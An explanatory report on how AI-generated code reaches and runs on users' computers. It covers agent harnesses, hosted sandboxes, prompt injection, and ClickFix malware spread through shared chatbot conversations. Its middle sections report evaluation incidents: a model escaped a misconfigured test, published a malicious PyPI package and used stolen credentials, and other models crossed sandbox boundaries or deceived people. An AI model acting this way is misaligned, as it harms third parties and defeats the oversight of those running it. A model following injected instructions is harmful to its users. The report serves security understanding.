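# Running AI-generated code on users' own machines, outside the AI company's control

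## From model output to a running program

Large language models write code, and people run much of it on their own computers. Some copy a command from a chat window and paste it into a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer. Others use a coding agent, a model connected to software that lets it read files and run commands in a loop, and leave it to work on a project for minutes or hours. The provider, the company that trains the model and serves it to users, can monitor and restrict what happens on its own servers. It has much less control over the host, the computer that runs the code, including its files, stored passwords and network access.

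Programmers have adopted coding agents quickly. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Other companies' software connects to Claude through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for almost half of a sample of nearly a million actions that Claude requested through the API.

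### Text, processes and permissions

A model's output is text, which does nothing by itself. A command that would wipe a disk is harmless in a chat window. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, the model "never runs anything on its own". Some other program has to pass the text to a shell or an interpreter, which turns written commands into actions. A process, meaning a running program that belongs to someone's account, exists only once this happens.

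When a process tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the account running the process may open it. The check does not depend on who wrote the code, so code from a model can do whatever the person who ran it can do. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) notes that an unrestricted shell command can therefore send data over the network, open files that hold passwords, alter a project's recorded history and install more software.

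Permissions also pass down from one process to the next. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the agent, its shell and the compiler that the shell starts all run under a single account. The paper examines the problem this causes for a researcher who wants the compiler to read a file but not the agent, since the operating system's ordinary file permissions cannot allow one and block the other.

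A process's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has, regardless of how likely that damage is. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It observes that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown because people keep giving agents more access. A script that could destroy only holiday photographs on a laptop that holds nothing else could damage a company's servers if it ran on an engineer's laptop that holds the keys to them.

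### The agent loop

When a model suggests a command in a chat, the user has to copy it into the shell. A coding agent instead passes commands to the shell through its harness, the software around the model that carries out the model's requests, returns the results and applies permissions.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of tools, which are actions the model can request, such as running a shell command. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs any tool call, adds the output to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The cycle stops when a reply contains no tool call. Bouras and colleagues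 write the same loop in symbols. Given a context *ctx*, the model emits a pair (*t*, *a*), a tool and its arguments. The harness executes the pair, obtains an observation *o* and appends it to *ctx* to form the next context.

Suppose a user asks for a fix to a failing test. The model's first reply requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and returns the error message. The second reply requests the file mentioned in the error message, the third requests an edit to it, and the fourth requests another test run. The fifth reply tells the user that the test now passes. The provider's servers generate the text of all five replies, while the harness carries out the four requested actions on the user's laptop. Bolin notes that a single turn of this kind can include hundreds of tool calls.

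Such a loop takes very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small research agent whose whole loop is 18 lines of Python. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, one of which is about 100 lines long in total. A provider therefore can't assume much about the software that receives its model's output, which may be a polished product with several layers of checks or a weekend project with none.

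*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a model's reply as "a request, not a decision"; the harness makes the decision. A harness can get that decision wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, Joshi lists a fault in which the connection drops partway through a reply and the harness runs the half-written command anyway.

The loop also gives the model text that the user didn't write, because file contents and command output are added to the same conversation as the user's request. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions where a model will read them to try to make it follow them. The instructions may be in a project's documentation, a source code comment, a web page or the output of a test.

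Bouras and colleagues treat prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that uses one party's authority on another's behalf. The harness has the user's privileges, and the model chooses which files and commands to use them on. Anyone who can influence that choice can also make some use of those privileges.

### Six steps from the server to the host

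Between the model and a changed file on somebody's laptop there are six steps, and different parties control them.

1. Generation. The model produces the text. When it runs on the provider's servers the provider controls this step, through training, standing instructions and filters on the output. Even so, it doesn't control all of the input: in Codex, according to Bolin, OpenAI's server sets the content of the top-level system message, while the software on the user's machine supplies the tools and the working instructions.
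2. Transfer. The text crosses the network to a browser, an app or a harness. The provider can withhold a reply until it sends it, and can't retrieve it afterwards. Replies usually stream out a few words at a time, so part of one may have arrived before a filter cuts off the rest.
3. Authorisation. Somebody or something lets the code run. This may be the user pressing Enter, or an approval prompt, which is a question that the harness puts to the user before it runs a command. It may also be an allowlist, a list of commands that the harness runs without asking. The user and whoever configured the harness control this step.
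4. Execution. A shell or interpreter starts the process. The host's operating system governs it, and so does any sandbox, a boundary on the files and network that the process can reach. Control lies with whoever administers the host, who on a work laptop may be the employer.
5. Effect. Files change, data leaves, new software arrives. The host's permissions set the limits on the machine itself. Beyond it, the limits depend on what other services, such as a company database, allow to someone who presents the user's credentials.
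6. Observation. Somebody finds out what happened. The harness chooses what to return to the model and what to log, and the user sees whatever appears on the screen.

The provider controls the first step, and the second until the output is sent. When there is a harness, the provider also regains some visibility at the observation step, because the results return to its servers as input for the next reply. This affects privacy too, since whatever the agent reads on the host leaves the machine, while what a compiler reads normally stays there. But a harness returns what a command printed, which can be a poor guide to what the command did, since a command that deletes four thousand files will often print nothing.

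### One script in five settings

Suppose a user whose disk is nearly full asks a model for a script that deletes log files more than thirty days old. The model writes a short Python script that mistakenly starts one folder too high, so running it would delete old documents along with the logs.

If the script runs in the provider's hosted interpreter, the mistake does almost no harm. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in an isolated container on Anthropic's systems, with a temporary file system and no access to the files on the user's machine. The script can delete only copies of files the user uploaded, and Anthropic can halt it at any point and record everything it does. But the user's disk is still full, and to clear it she needs a program that can reach her files.

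The provider's own agent on her laptop can reach the documents. Claude Code works on the user's machine with access to its files, shell and network, and by default it asks her before it runs a script like this one. If she approves, the script deletes the documents. Anthropic wrote the harness, so it chose this default and can change it in the next version, but she can change it too. Because Claude Code is its own product, Anthropic can link the requests of a session and follow the work from start to finish. It receives the script and then, most likely, an empty result. The laptop holds the fullest record, because the program saves every message, tool use and result there in a plain text file, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Even that record contains results only as the harness received them, so it shows little about a deletion that produces no output.

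She might instead use a third party's agent that calls the provider's model through its API. The seven open-source harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' sample all work with models from several providers. One of them, Pi, connects to 35 providers and has no sandbox, by design. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) explains that the harness and its tools usually run on the user's machine, while the remote service receives the prompts, the accumulated context and the feedback from local execution. The provider therefore still receives a good deal of text, but has more trouble interpreting it. Anthropic says that it has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions, and that it can't determine whether anyone executed a financial trade that Claude ordered through the API.

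Responsibility is diluted in the same way. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* documents 30 agent products and finds that most combine one company's model with another's software. It concludes that no single entity in the chain is clearly responsible. The model provider, the harness maker and the user who switched off the approval prompt could each blame the others for the missing documents.

With copy and paste, there is no harness. The user pastes the eight lines into a terminal, whether or not she has read them, and the operating system runs them with her permissions. The provider knows that it sent a script but can't tell whether she ran it unless she returns to the chat, for example to report that her documents are missing.

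In the remaining setting, the model itself is on her computer. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Small open-weight models run on ordinary hardware. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), for example, reports trials of a coding model on an Apple M2 computer with 24 GB of memory. OpenAI doesn't receive or process the data people send to their own copies of gpt-oss, its open-weight family, unless they choose to share it. In its *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI acknowledges that after release it can't add safeguards or revoke access if attackers retrain the models to do harm.

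*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can trivially switch off any filter that ships with the weights. It puts downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than 3 million a month.

How much this setting matters depends on how good the models are. Valente tried two small open-weight models as the basis for a research agent, found them generally unsatisfactory, and moved to a commercial one. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company, which then takes the provider's place in the chain.

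| Setting | Who can stop the script | Who sees what it did |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's hosted interpreter | The provider, at every step | The provider, in full; the user, as far as the chat shows it |
| Provider's agent on a laptop | The provider until it sends the reply, and through its harness's defaults; after that the user and the host's administrator | The user, with a local log; the provider, as far as the harness returns output |
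| Third party's agent using the provider's API | The provider until it sends the reply; after that the harness's maker (through its defaults), the user and the host's administrator | The user; the provider, as separate requests that it can't reliably link |
| Copy and paste from a chat | The provider until it sends the reply; after that the user and the host's administrator | The user |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The user and the host's administrator | The user |

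### Three sources of risk and the containment gap

The documents were deleted because the model made an error. Anthropic divides the security risks of agents into three groups, according to where the harm begins. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, either out of malice or through carelessness, for example by having it run a destructive command they don't understand. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Weaker models do this mostly by misreading the situation. Stronger models make fewer such errors but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid, and Anthropic has seen Claude models get out of a sandbox to finish a task. In the third group, outside attackers work through the files, tools and network connections the agent uses, by prompt injection or conventional attacks on the harness.

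These categories describe causes, which can be hard to tell apart on the host. The same documents would have been deleted if the user had carelessly asked for the wrong folder, or if an attacker's note in a documentation file had led the model to it.

One of Anthropic's own exercises fits more than one category. In February 2026 a researcher there emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and persuaded the colleague to launch Claude Code with it. The prompt hid an instruction among its routine steps to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was outside, but the instruction came from the user, so a filter on the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have stopped the attack, such as egress control, which restricts the network destinations to which a process can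 send data. Such limits work the same way whichever of the three sources causes the problem, but on a user's machine they work only if somebody has set them up.

The containment gap is the stretch between model output leaving the provider's servers and taking effect on a host that the provider neither controls nor monitors. In the six-step sequence, it begins after transfer and runs through authorisation and execution to the effect. A hosted interpreter has no containment gap because the provider owns the host, while copying and pasting code onto a user's own machine leaves the whole gap in place.

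Agents on a laptop fall in between, but they narrow the gap less than it might seem. The provider receives the output of a command only after the command has run. By then the documents are gone, and the provider can only withhold the next reply. Its servers may also be the wrong place for a check. Anthropic needed to tell genuine requests by Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, from requests made with an attacker's key. It had to put the check on the user's computer, because at the server a Cowork request looks like one from any other client.

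Downloaded open-weight models fit the definition only loosely, because the provider releases the weights once instead of sending output from its servers. Every step from generation onward happens on a machine the provider can't see.

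## Code interpreters on the provider's servers

The hosted interpreter runs code in a temporary container, a walled-off group of processes with its own file system. The disk-cleaning script did almost no harm there. The interpreter suits tasks that need only a few uploaded files. If the same user uploads a spreadsheet to claude.ai and asks for a chart, Claude writes a program that reads the copy in the container and saves an image for her to download.

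### How gVisor separates the code from the server

Programs open files and use the network by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary containers share the kernel of the server they run on, so a kernel bug could let code in one container reach the server or another customer's data. Anthropic runs Claude's containers under gVisor, an open-source program that puts a second kernel between the code and the server's kernel.

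This second kernel, the Sentry, intercepts and handles every system call the program makes. In an example from gVisor's documentation, a process requests its own identification number, and the Sentry looks up the number in a table of the processes inside the sandbox and returns it. The server's real kernel never receives the call, and the process doesn't appear when an administrator lists the processes on the server. The Sentry uses the real kernel for many of its own operations, but the program can't call that kernel directly.

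To achieve this separation, gVisor's programmers had to rewrite the Linux system call interface from scratch, so a program can't use any Linux feature that they left out. They chose the Go language because it rules out several kinds of memory error common in kernels, though according to gVisor's documentation, Go often slows things down.

gVisor doesn't judge what the code is trying to do. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a program in the sandbox can still change the files inside its container and make network connections. Whoever runs the service has to close the network separately.

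Code running on the provider's servers can't reach the user's machine, so the risk falls on the provider and its other customers. Anthropic says its work before launching the feature was mostly traditional security engineering, such as configuring networks and setting up authentication between internal services. Its reviewers concentrated on the parts Anthropic had built around gVisor, since gVisor itself had already withstood years of attacks.

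### What the isolation costs

The version of the interpreter that Anthropic offers to programmers through its API has no access to the user's disk or the internet. Claude can't download packages and can use only the libraries already installed, according to Anthropic's documentation. Programmers who want it to analyse their own data must upload it. If a project depends on a company database or an unusual library, Claude can write code for it in the container but can't test that code properly.

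Programmers who use the API can return to the same container in later requests. According to *Code Execution Tool*, a guide from the software company Agno, Anthropic keeps the container's data, including uploads and output, for up to 30 days. Closing the container ends a malicious program's access, but the user's data may stay on Anthropic's systems for weeks.

### How code leaves the container

The simplest way for code to leave the provider's servers is for the user to download it. If she saves the disk-cleaning script and runs it on her laptop, it has the same access as if she had pasted it into a terminal. A successful trial in the container may mislead her. The script found three uploaded log files there and deleted the right ones, but on the laptop it will run on a folder that also holds her documents.

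Some hosted products also need a network connection. Claude Code on the web copies the user's project from GitHub to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and the user's settings determine how much of the internet that machine can reach. InfoQ (2025) reports that the sandbox holds only a limited credential and that a proxy, a program that relays traffic, attaches the credential GitHub accepts only after checking that the agent is sending changes to the permitted branch of the project. This controls where the code goes, but colleagues who later fetch that branch and run it do so on their own machines, with their own permissions.

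### The PyPI incident

A network connection can also be open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a security test in which a model put a malicious package on PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from.

The model was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies to selected partners. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But the machines did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

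The session ran to 1,881 actions. By about action 30, the model had reached the real internet using credentials it found in the exercise. It also found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, and by action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number, and got the account around action 1,400.

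The package ran on 15 outside systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. There, the package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to access the company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the session timed out while the model was preparing another one.

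At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet" and reasoned that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay". It then decided that its surroundings were simulated after all. It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the sites' security certificates, though they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign of staging. When scanners began to install the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

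Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time. On 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and found the PyPI case and two others the next. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems the models had entered. The two it could reach hadn't detected anything. *Edition 14* of a newsletter on investigative methods (Hakan, 2026) used PyPI's public records to date the upload to 18 July, six days before Anthropic found it.

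Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing an environment that may differ from the real one.

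### How the accounts differ

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, counts four incidents, one more than the July account. The July account covered the PyPI case, a case in which a research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, and four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The search behind that account had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic's staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. The transcripts included a case from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total from six runs to seven. A much wider search found nothing else as serious.

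Neither count includes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The accounts also describe the 15 systems differently. In July Anthropic identified the one that leaked its credentials as a security company's scanner, which could suggest that the other 14 belonged to ordinary users. By September it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to inspect them.

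Anthropic first said the package was available for roughly an hour, then about 90 minutes, and on 10 September corrected this to less than an hour. Hakan found that PyPI had quarantined it within 18 minutes of its publication. He also counted 19 downloads by pip, Python's standard installer, which could have come from 15 systems because one machine can download a package more than once. The genuine package with the similar name had about 778,000 downloads that day, so ordinary programmers could well have downloaded the lookalike if it had stayed up longer.

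### Did the model believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic changed its explanation too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still places the main problem in the supply chain for evaluations. The misconfiguration explains how the model got out, but Anthropic's later experiments make it hard to accept that the model carried on simply because it thought the systems were simulated.

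In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original session one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the original session, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the session from chosen points with edited evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. The only edit that kept it from using the original route in every replay was a flat statement that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

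Reminders about the limits of the task quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restricting it to the named systems came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. A coding session can include hundreds of tool calls, so if other models behave similarly, a restriction that a user states once at the start may have little effect by the end.

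Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, but it now considers it a mistake to have left out deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on these tasks and one without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one.

### The replication

Anthropic measured how often such behaviour occurs by building simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

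These figures probably overstate how often the models would behave this way in a fixed environment, because the automated auditor running the exercises tries to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the models also wrote, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake, so the figures can't show what they would do if they were convinced that everything was real. The gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is more informative than any of the three percentages, since all three models faced the same kind of test.

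### Ordinary products

The model didn't have to break through anything to reach the internet. The incident wasn't a failure of gVisor or of the interpreter in claude.ai, but the network setting matters for hosted products too. Even if a container perfectly protects the server's kernel, code running inside it can publish a package if the container's network is open.

The test also left out safeguards that apply to customers using Anthropic's generally available models. When Anthropic ran the filters from Claude Fable 5 and two other released models on transcripts of the three July incidents, each filter reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions described an attack. When the filters checked only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. But partners with access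 to Mythos 5 use it without these cybersecurity filters, and in August Anthropic was still developing safety practices for these partners.

Filters that look for hacking may be less help when an agent oversteps during ordinary programming. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, but its own simulations give some reason for doubt. It deliberately set software and data engineering tasks that the models couldn't finish without probing or breaking a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These figures don't measure how often users set such tasks by accident, for instance by asking an agent to install something from a site that its sandbox blocks.

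## Commands copied from a chat into a terminal

When a user copies a command from a chat into a terminal, the shell runs it with all the user's permissions. Unlike code in a hosted interpreter, the command doesn't pass through a harness that could block it, and it isn't sandboxed unless the user has set up a sandbox.

The provider can't see what happens to a command after the user copies it, even when it is investigating that user. In October 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably belonging to Russian-speaking criminals, that had used ChatGPT to write parts of password-stealing programs. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes the code in some detail, but the company says it is "not able to independently verify any off-platform activity". It knows no more about what an ordinary user, whom it has not investigated, does with a disk-cleaning command.

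The user's computer doesn't keep a good record either. The browser saves the page in its history and the shell usually saves recent commands, but nothing links the two, so investigators have to match them by hand. Nagar, Waugh and Ragazzi, of the security company Kroll, had to read the Chrome history of an infected Mac to learn that its owner had been following a ChatGPT conversation.

macOS does briefly hold most of the missing record. When someone pastes text, version 26.4 generates an internal event that contains the text, the app it came from and the app that received it, as Wardle found in *No Paste for You!* (2026) by taking apart Apple's malware scanner. Apple lets only its own software read these events, so other companies' security tools can't use them.

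### Three ways a pasted command can do harm

The answer may be well intended but wrong for the user's machine, as with the script that started one folder too high and deleted the user's documents. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) argues that Mac users have stopped learning the system's graphical tools and are instead "blindly entering magic spells in Terminal". It partly blames search engines and AI assistants, which tend to suggest commands to paste because they work mainly in text.

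Nobody knows how often such mistakes happen. Security companies hear about malware because their software detects it, but that software is unlikely to flag a user deleting her own documents with her own permissions. The lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that the mistakes are rare.

A chatbot that searches the web could also, in principle, be led by prompt injection to repeat a malicious command from a page it reads. In the closest recorded case, attackers instead used a chatbot's standing instructions. ChatGPT lets users build and share customised versions of it, called custom GPTs. In September 2026, according to *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026), attackers built one named Plus 5.6, which looked like ordinary ChatGPT, and used Google adverts to bring people to it. It told visitors that the service was short of capacity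 and sent them to a "backup domain". There, a fake test for human visitors asked them to paste a command, which gave the attackers remote control of the machine, including its camera and microphone. The command came from the attackers' website rather than from the chatbot. The security company Huntress counted at least 40 infections.

In the remaining case, an attacker prepares a chat and publishes it for others to follow. ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all let users share a conversation as a public web page. Someone reading that page isn't talking to the model, so the model's training and filters applied only to the attacker's session. The attacker could keep trying until those safeguards failed, then publish only the useful part.

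Security companies class most of these attacks as ClickFix, a technique in which attackers persuade people to run a harmful command themselves, often by presenting it as a repair or a test to prove they are human. ClickFix doesn't need AI. Microsoft's *TerminalFix campaign deploys reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (2026) describes hacked websites that direct Windows users to paste a command into a terminal. A prompt pasted into a coding agent, as in Anthropic's February exercise, can work in much the same way.

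### Do people read what they paste?

There doesn't seem to be a good figure for how often people run terminal commands from a chatbot without reading them. The nearest evidence is about program code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 accounts in which researchers described how they check code from AI assistants. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to see whether it worked. Researchers mentioned reading the code in only 19.4% of the accounts and asking the AI to explain it in 2.8%.

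Some people probably read the code without thinking to mention it, so the share who read it may be higher. But the most common check, running the code, doesn't protect against a destructive command, because the damage happens when the command runs. These were also people who write programs for their research. Someone who only wants to fix the sound on her Mac may not be able to judge a command even if she reads it.

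### The ChatGPT and Grok campaigns

In December 2025 two security companies described attacks that used shared chats to spread AMOS (Atomic macOS Stealer), a program that steals passwords and other valuable data from Macs.

Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes an advert that appeared when people searched Google for Atlas, OpenAI's new browser. The advert led to the real ChatGPT site, where a shared conversation gave instructions for installing the browser by copying one line into the macOS Terminal. That line fetched a script, which asked for the system password and installed the AMOS infostealer and a second program that let the attackers control the Mac remotely. Kaspersky doesn't say how many people followed the instructions.

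The other lure was advice on freeing disk space. On 5 December Huntress investigated an AMOS alert from a Mac whose owner had searched for "Clear disk space on macOS". A ChatGPT conversation and a Grok conversation appeared near the top of the results, each with numbered steps and assurances that the commands were safe. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation and ran its command. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, a script then checked the owner's password in the background, used it to take full control of the machine, and looked for two cryptocurrency apps to replace with fakes.

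macOS gave no warning. Its Gatekeeper feature checks applications that users download, but it doesn't inspect commands that they paste into a terminal. Huntress found similar malicious results for several related searches, so there were probably other victims, but its report covers only this one and gives no total.

In the case Nagar and colleagues investigated, the ChatGPT conversation offered a fix for a Mac's sound, and the fix installed the same malware. They also give no total.

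The accounts differ on why the disk-cleaning chats ranked so high. Huntress attributes it to manipulation of the search rankings. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025), which draws on an interview with Semon, who co-wrote the Huntress report, describes a sponsored result. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) also blames adverts. If they were adverts, Google could have vetted or refused the advertiser.

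It is also unclear if the chatbots wrote the instructions. Kaspersky says the attackers used carefully designed prompts to make ChatGPT produce its guide, then removed the earlier part of the exchange. When Nagar and colleagues tried what seemed to be the original prompt for the sound fix, ChatGPT replied with a safety message. Semon suggested to IT Brew that attackers might have made the platform load text from an outside page and display it as though the model had written it. In that case, training the model to refuse such requests wouldn't have helped.

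### Shared Claude chats and MacSync

A larger operation followed in 2026. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* covers its activity from 8 April to 14 June. At first the attackers bought Google adverts that led to fake download pages for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar products. On 6 May they began sending people to shared conversations on claude.ai, and from 21 May Trend Micro saw them use only this method. It found at least 45 malicious chats before 21 May and 61 from then on.

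Many of the chats were written as if they came from "Apple Support". They contained instructions to open Terminal and paste a command, which installed MacSync, a program that steals browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reports that attackers using ChatGPT's name similarly moved from fake download sites to shared chats.

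Trend Micro's figure of more than 2,000 victims appears to be a count of page visits. Its figures for the six waves of attacks add up to 2,530 "traffic hits", including 626 visits to shared Claude chats. Trend Micro doesn't report how many of these visitors pasted the command.

Trend Micro told Anthropic about the campaign, and Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the chats and began adding safeguards to the sharing feature. But in mid-July, a month after Trend Micro's data ended, Huntress investigated another victim. *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* describes a Mac user who searched for how to install Claude Code, clicked an advert and followed the instructions in a shared chat on claude.ai. The malware, MacSync, got the user to give Terminal access to protected files and kept prompting for the account password until the user entered the right one. Huntress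 detected the same malware on a second Mac.

Other attackers used the trusted address to offer a download instead of a command. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reports that in July attackers imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app using Claude's artifacts feature, which lets users publish small web pages. The campaign hit more than 29 organisations. A government alert, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, reports that attackers published a fake notice on ChatGPT that the site was overloaded, with a button to download a desktop app.

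The adverts were still appearing in November, though the latest ones led to fake installer pages on other sites. ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) summarises research by the security company Cato Networks, which suspects that the attackers had hijacked the advertising accounts of unrelated businesses, including a nutrition company.

### Notices and takedowns

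The shared pages carried notices. ChatGPT displayed "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous" above the Atlas instructions. Kaspersky thinks a careful reader would have understood from this that a stranger had published the page. But the notice contains no warning about commands, and a reader who has never shared a chat may not know what it means.

In the July case, Claude's notice made things worse because it included the display name of whoever had shared the chat. The attacker had chosen "Apple Support", so Anthropic's banner appeared to confirm that Apple was involved. Claude's artifact pages carry a clearer notice, "Content is user-generated and unverified", but it didn't stop the July campaign.

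None of these notices appears in a live conversation, so they can't help a user whose own chatbot gives her a bad command. Warnings inside the chat might help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), volunteers used chatbots with a tool that displayed warnings about the risks of AI. They reported checking answers less often while the tool was on, perhaps because they relied on it to point out problems. When asked later about chats without the tool, 26 said they now checked more than before the study, 17 said about the same and two said less. The study relied on self-reports and covered chatbot answers in general, not terminal commands.

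Removing a malicious page protects anyone who hasn't yet followed its instructions, but removal often comes late. Huntress says such pages may stay up for hours or days. In May, Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* found malicious Claude chats still online after the adverts for them had apparently stopped. Attackers can also easily replace a page. OpenAI had taken down the custom GPT Plus 5.6 by 25 September, and by the end of the month researchers had found another from the same campaign.

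Trend Micro wants Anthropic to look for shared chats that contain terminal commands and receive visitors from paid adverts. This seems practical, because Anthropic stores the shared pages and can search them without knowing anything about the reader's computer. The search would not catch honest mistakes, because a disk-cleaning command that is wrong for a particular Mac can look the same as a correct one.

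### Paste warnings

Scammers used a similar trick years ago, persuading people to paste code into their browser's developer console. Firefox and Chrome responded by asking first-time users to type a phrase such as "allow pasting" before the console would accept pasted code.

Apple added a paste warning to Terminal in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026. The warning, quoted in Malwarebytes' *New macOS security feature will alert users about possible ClickFix attacks* (2026), says that macOS has blocked the paste and that scammers often give instructions to paste text into Terminal through "websites, chat agents, apps, files, or a phone call". Users can override the block by clicking Paste Anyway.

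Apple's *Terminal and script protections* explains that macOS's warning about pasting commands into Terminal doesn't depend on what the command does. It appears only if the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common programming tools, and the text comes from certain apps, such as web browsers and messaging apps. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* also mentions commands copied from chat agents. The warning also has a 24-hour grace period after a new Mac is set up, when many people install their software.

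These conditions spare programmers a warning they would soon learn to ignore, but they also keep it from many of the people the Claude campaign targeted. Trend Micro found that 82.8% of the traffic came from lures aimed at people looking for AI programming tools. Some of them may have been beginners, who would get the warning. Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware* quotes the security company Push Security, which thinks AI tools have made pasting install commands normal for people who can't tell a genuine command from a malicious one.

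The warning can also appear when a command isn't malicious but is wrong for the user's machine. It gives her a moment to reconsider, but the text is about scammers, and she got the command from a chatbot she chose to ask, so she has little reason not to click Paste Anyway.

A second protection covers programmers too. When someone pastes a command into any terminal app, macOS follows the processes it starts and checks the internet addresses they contact against a list of known malicious sites. It can also block behaviour typical of malware. Phorion, a company that sells Mac security software, points out that the address check works only for sites already on the list. Attackers change addresses often. Trend Micro counted 106 malicious hostnames in the Claude campaign. The address check also can't catch a command that only deletes the wrong folder, because that command doesn't contact any address.

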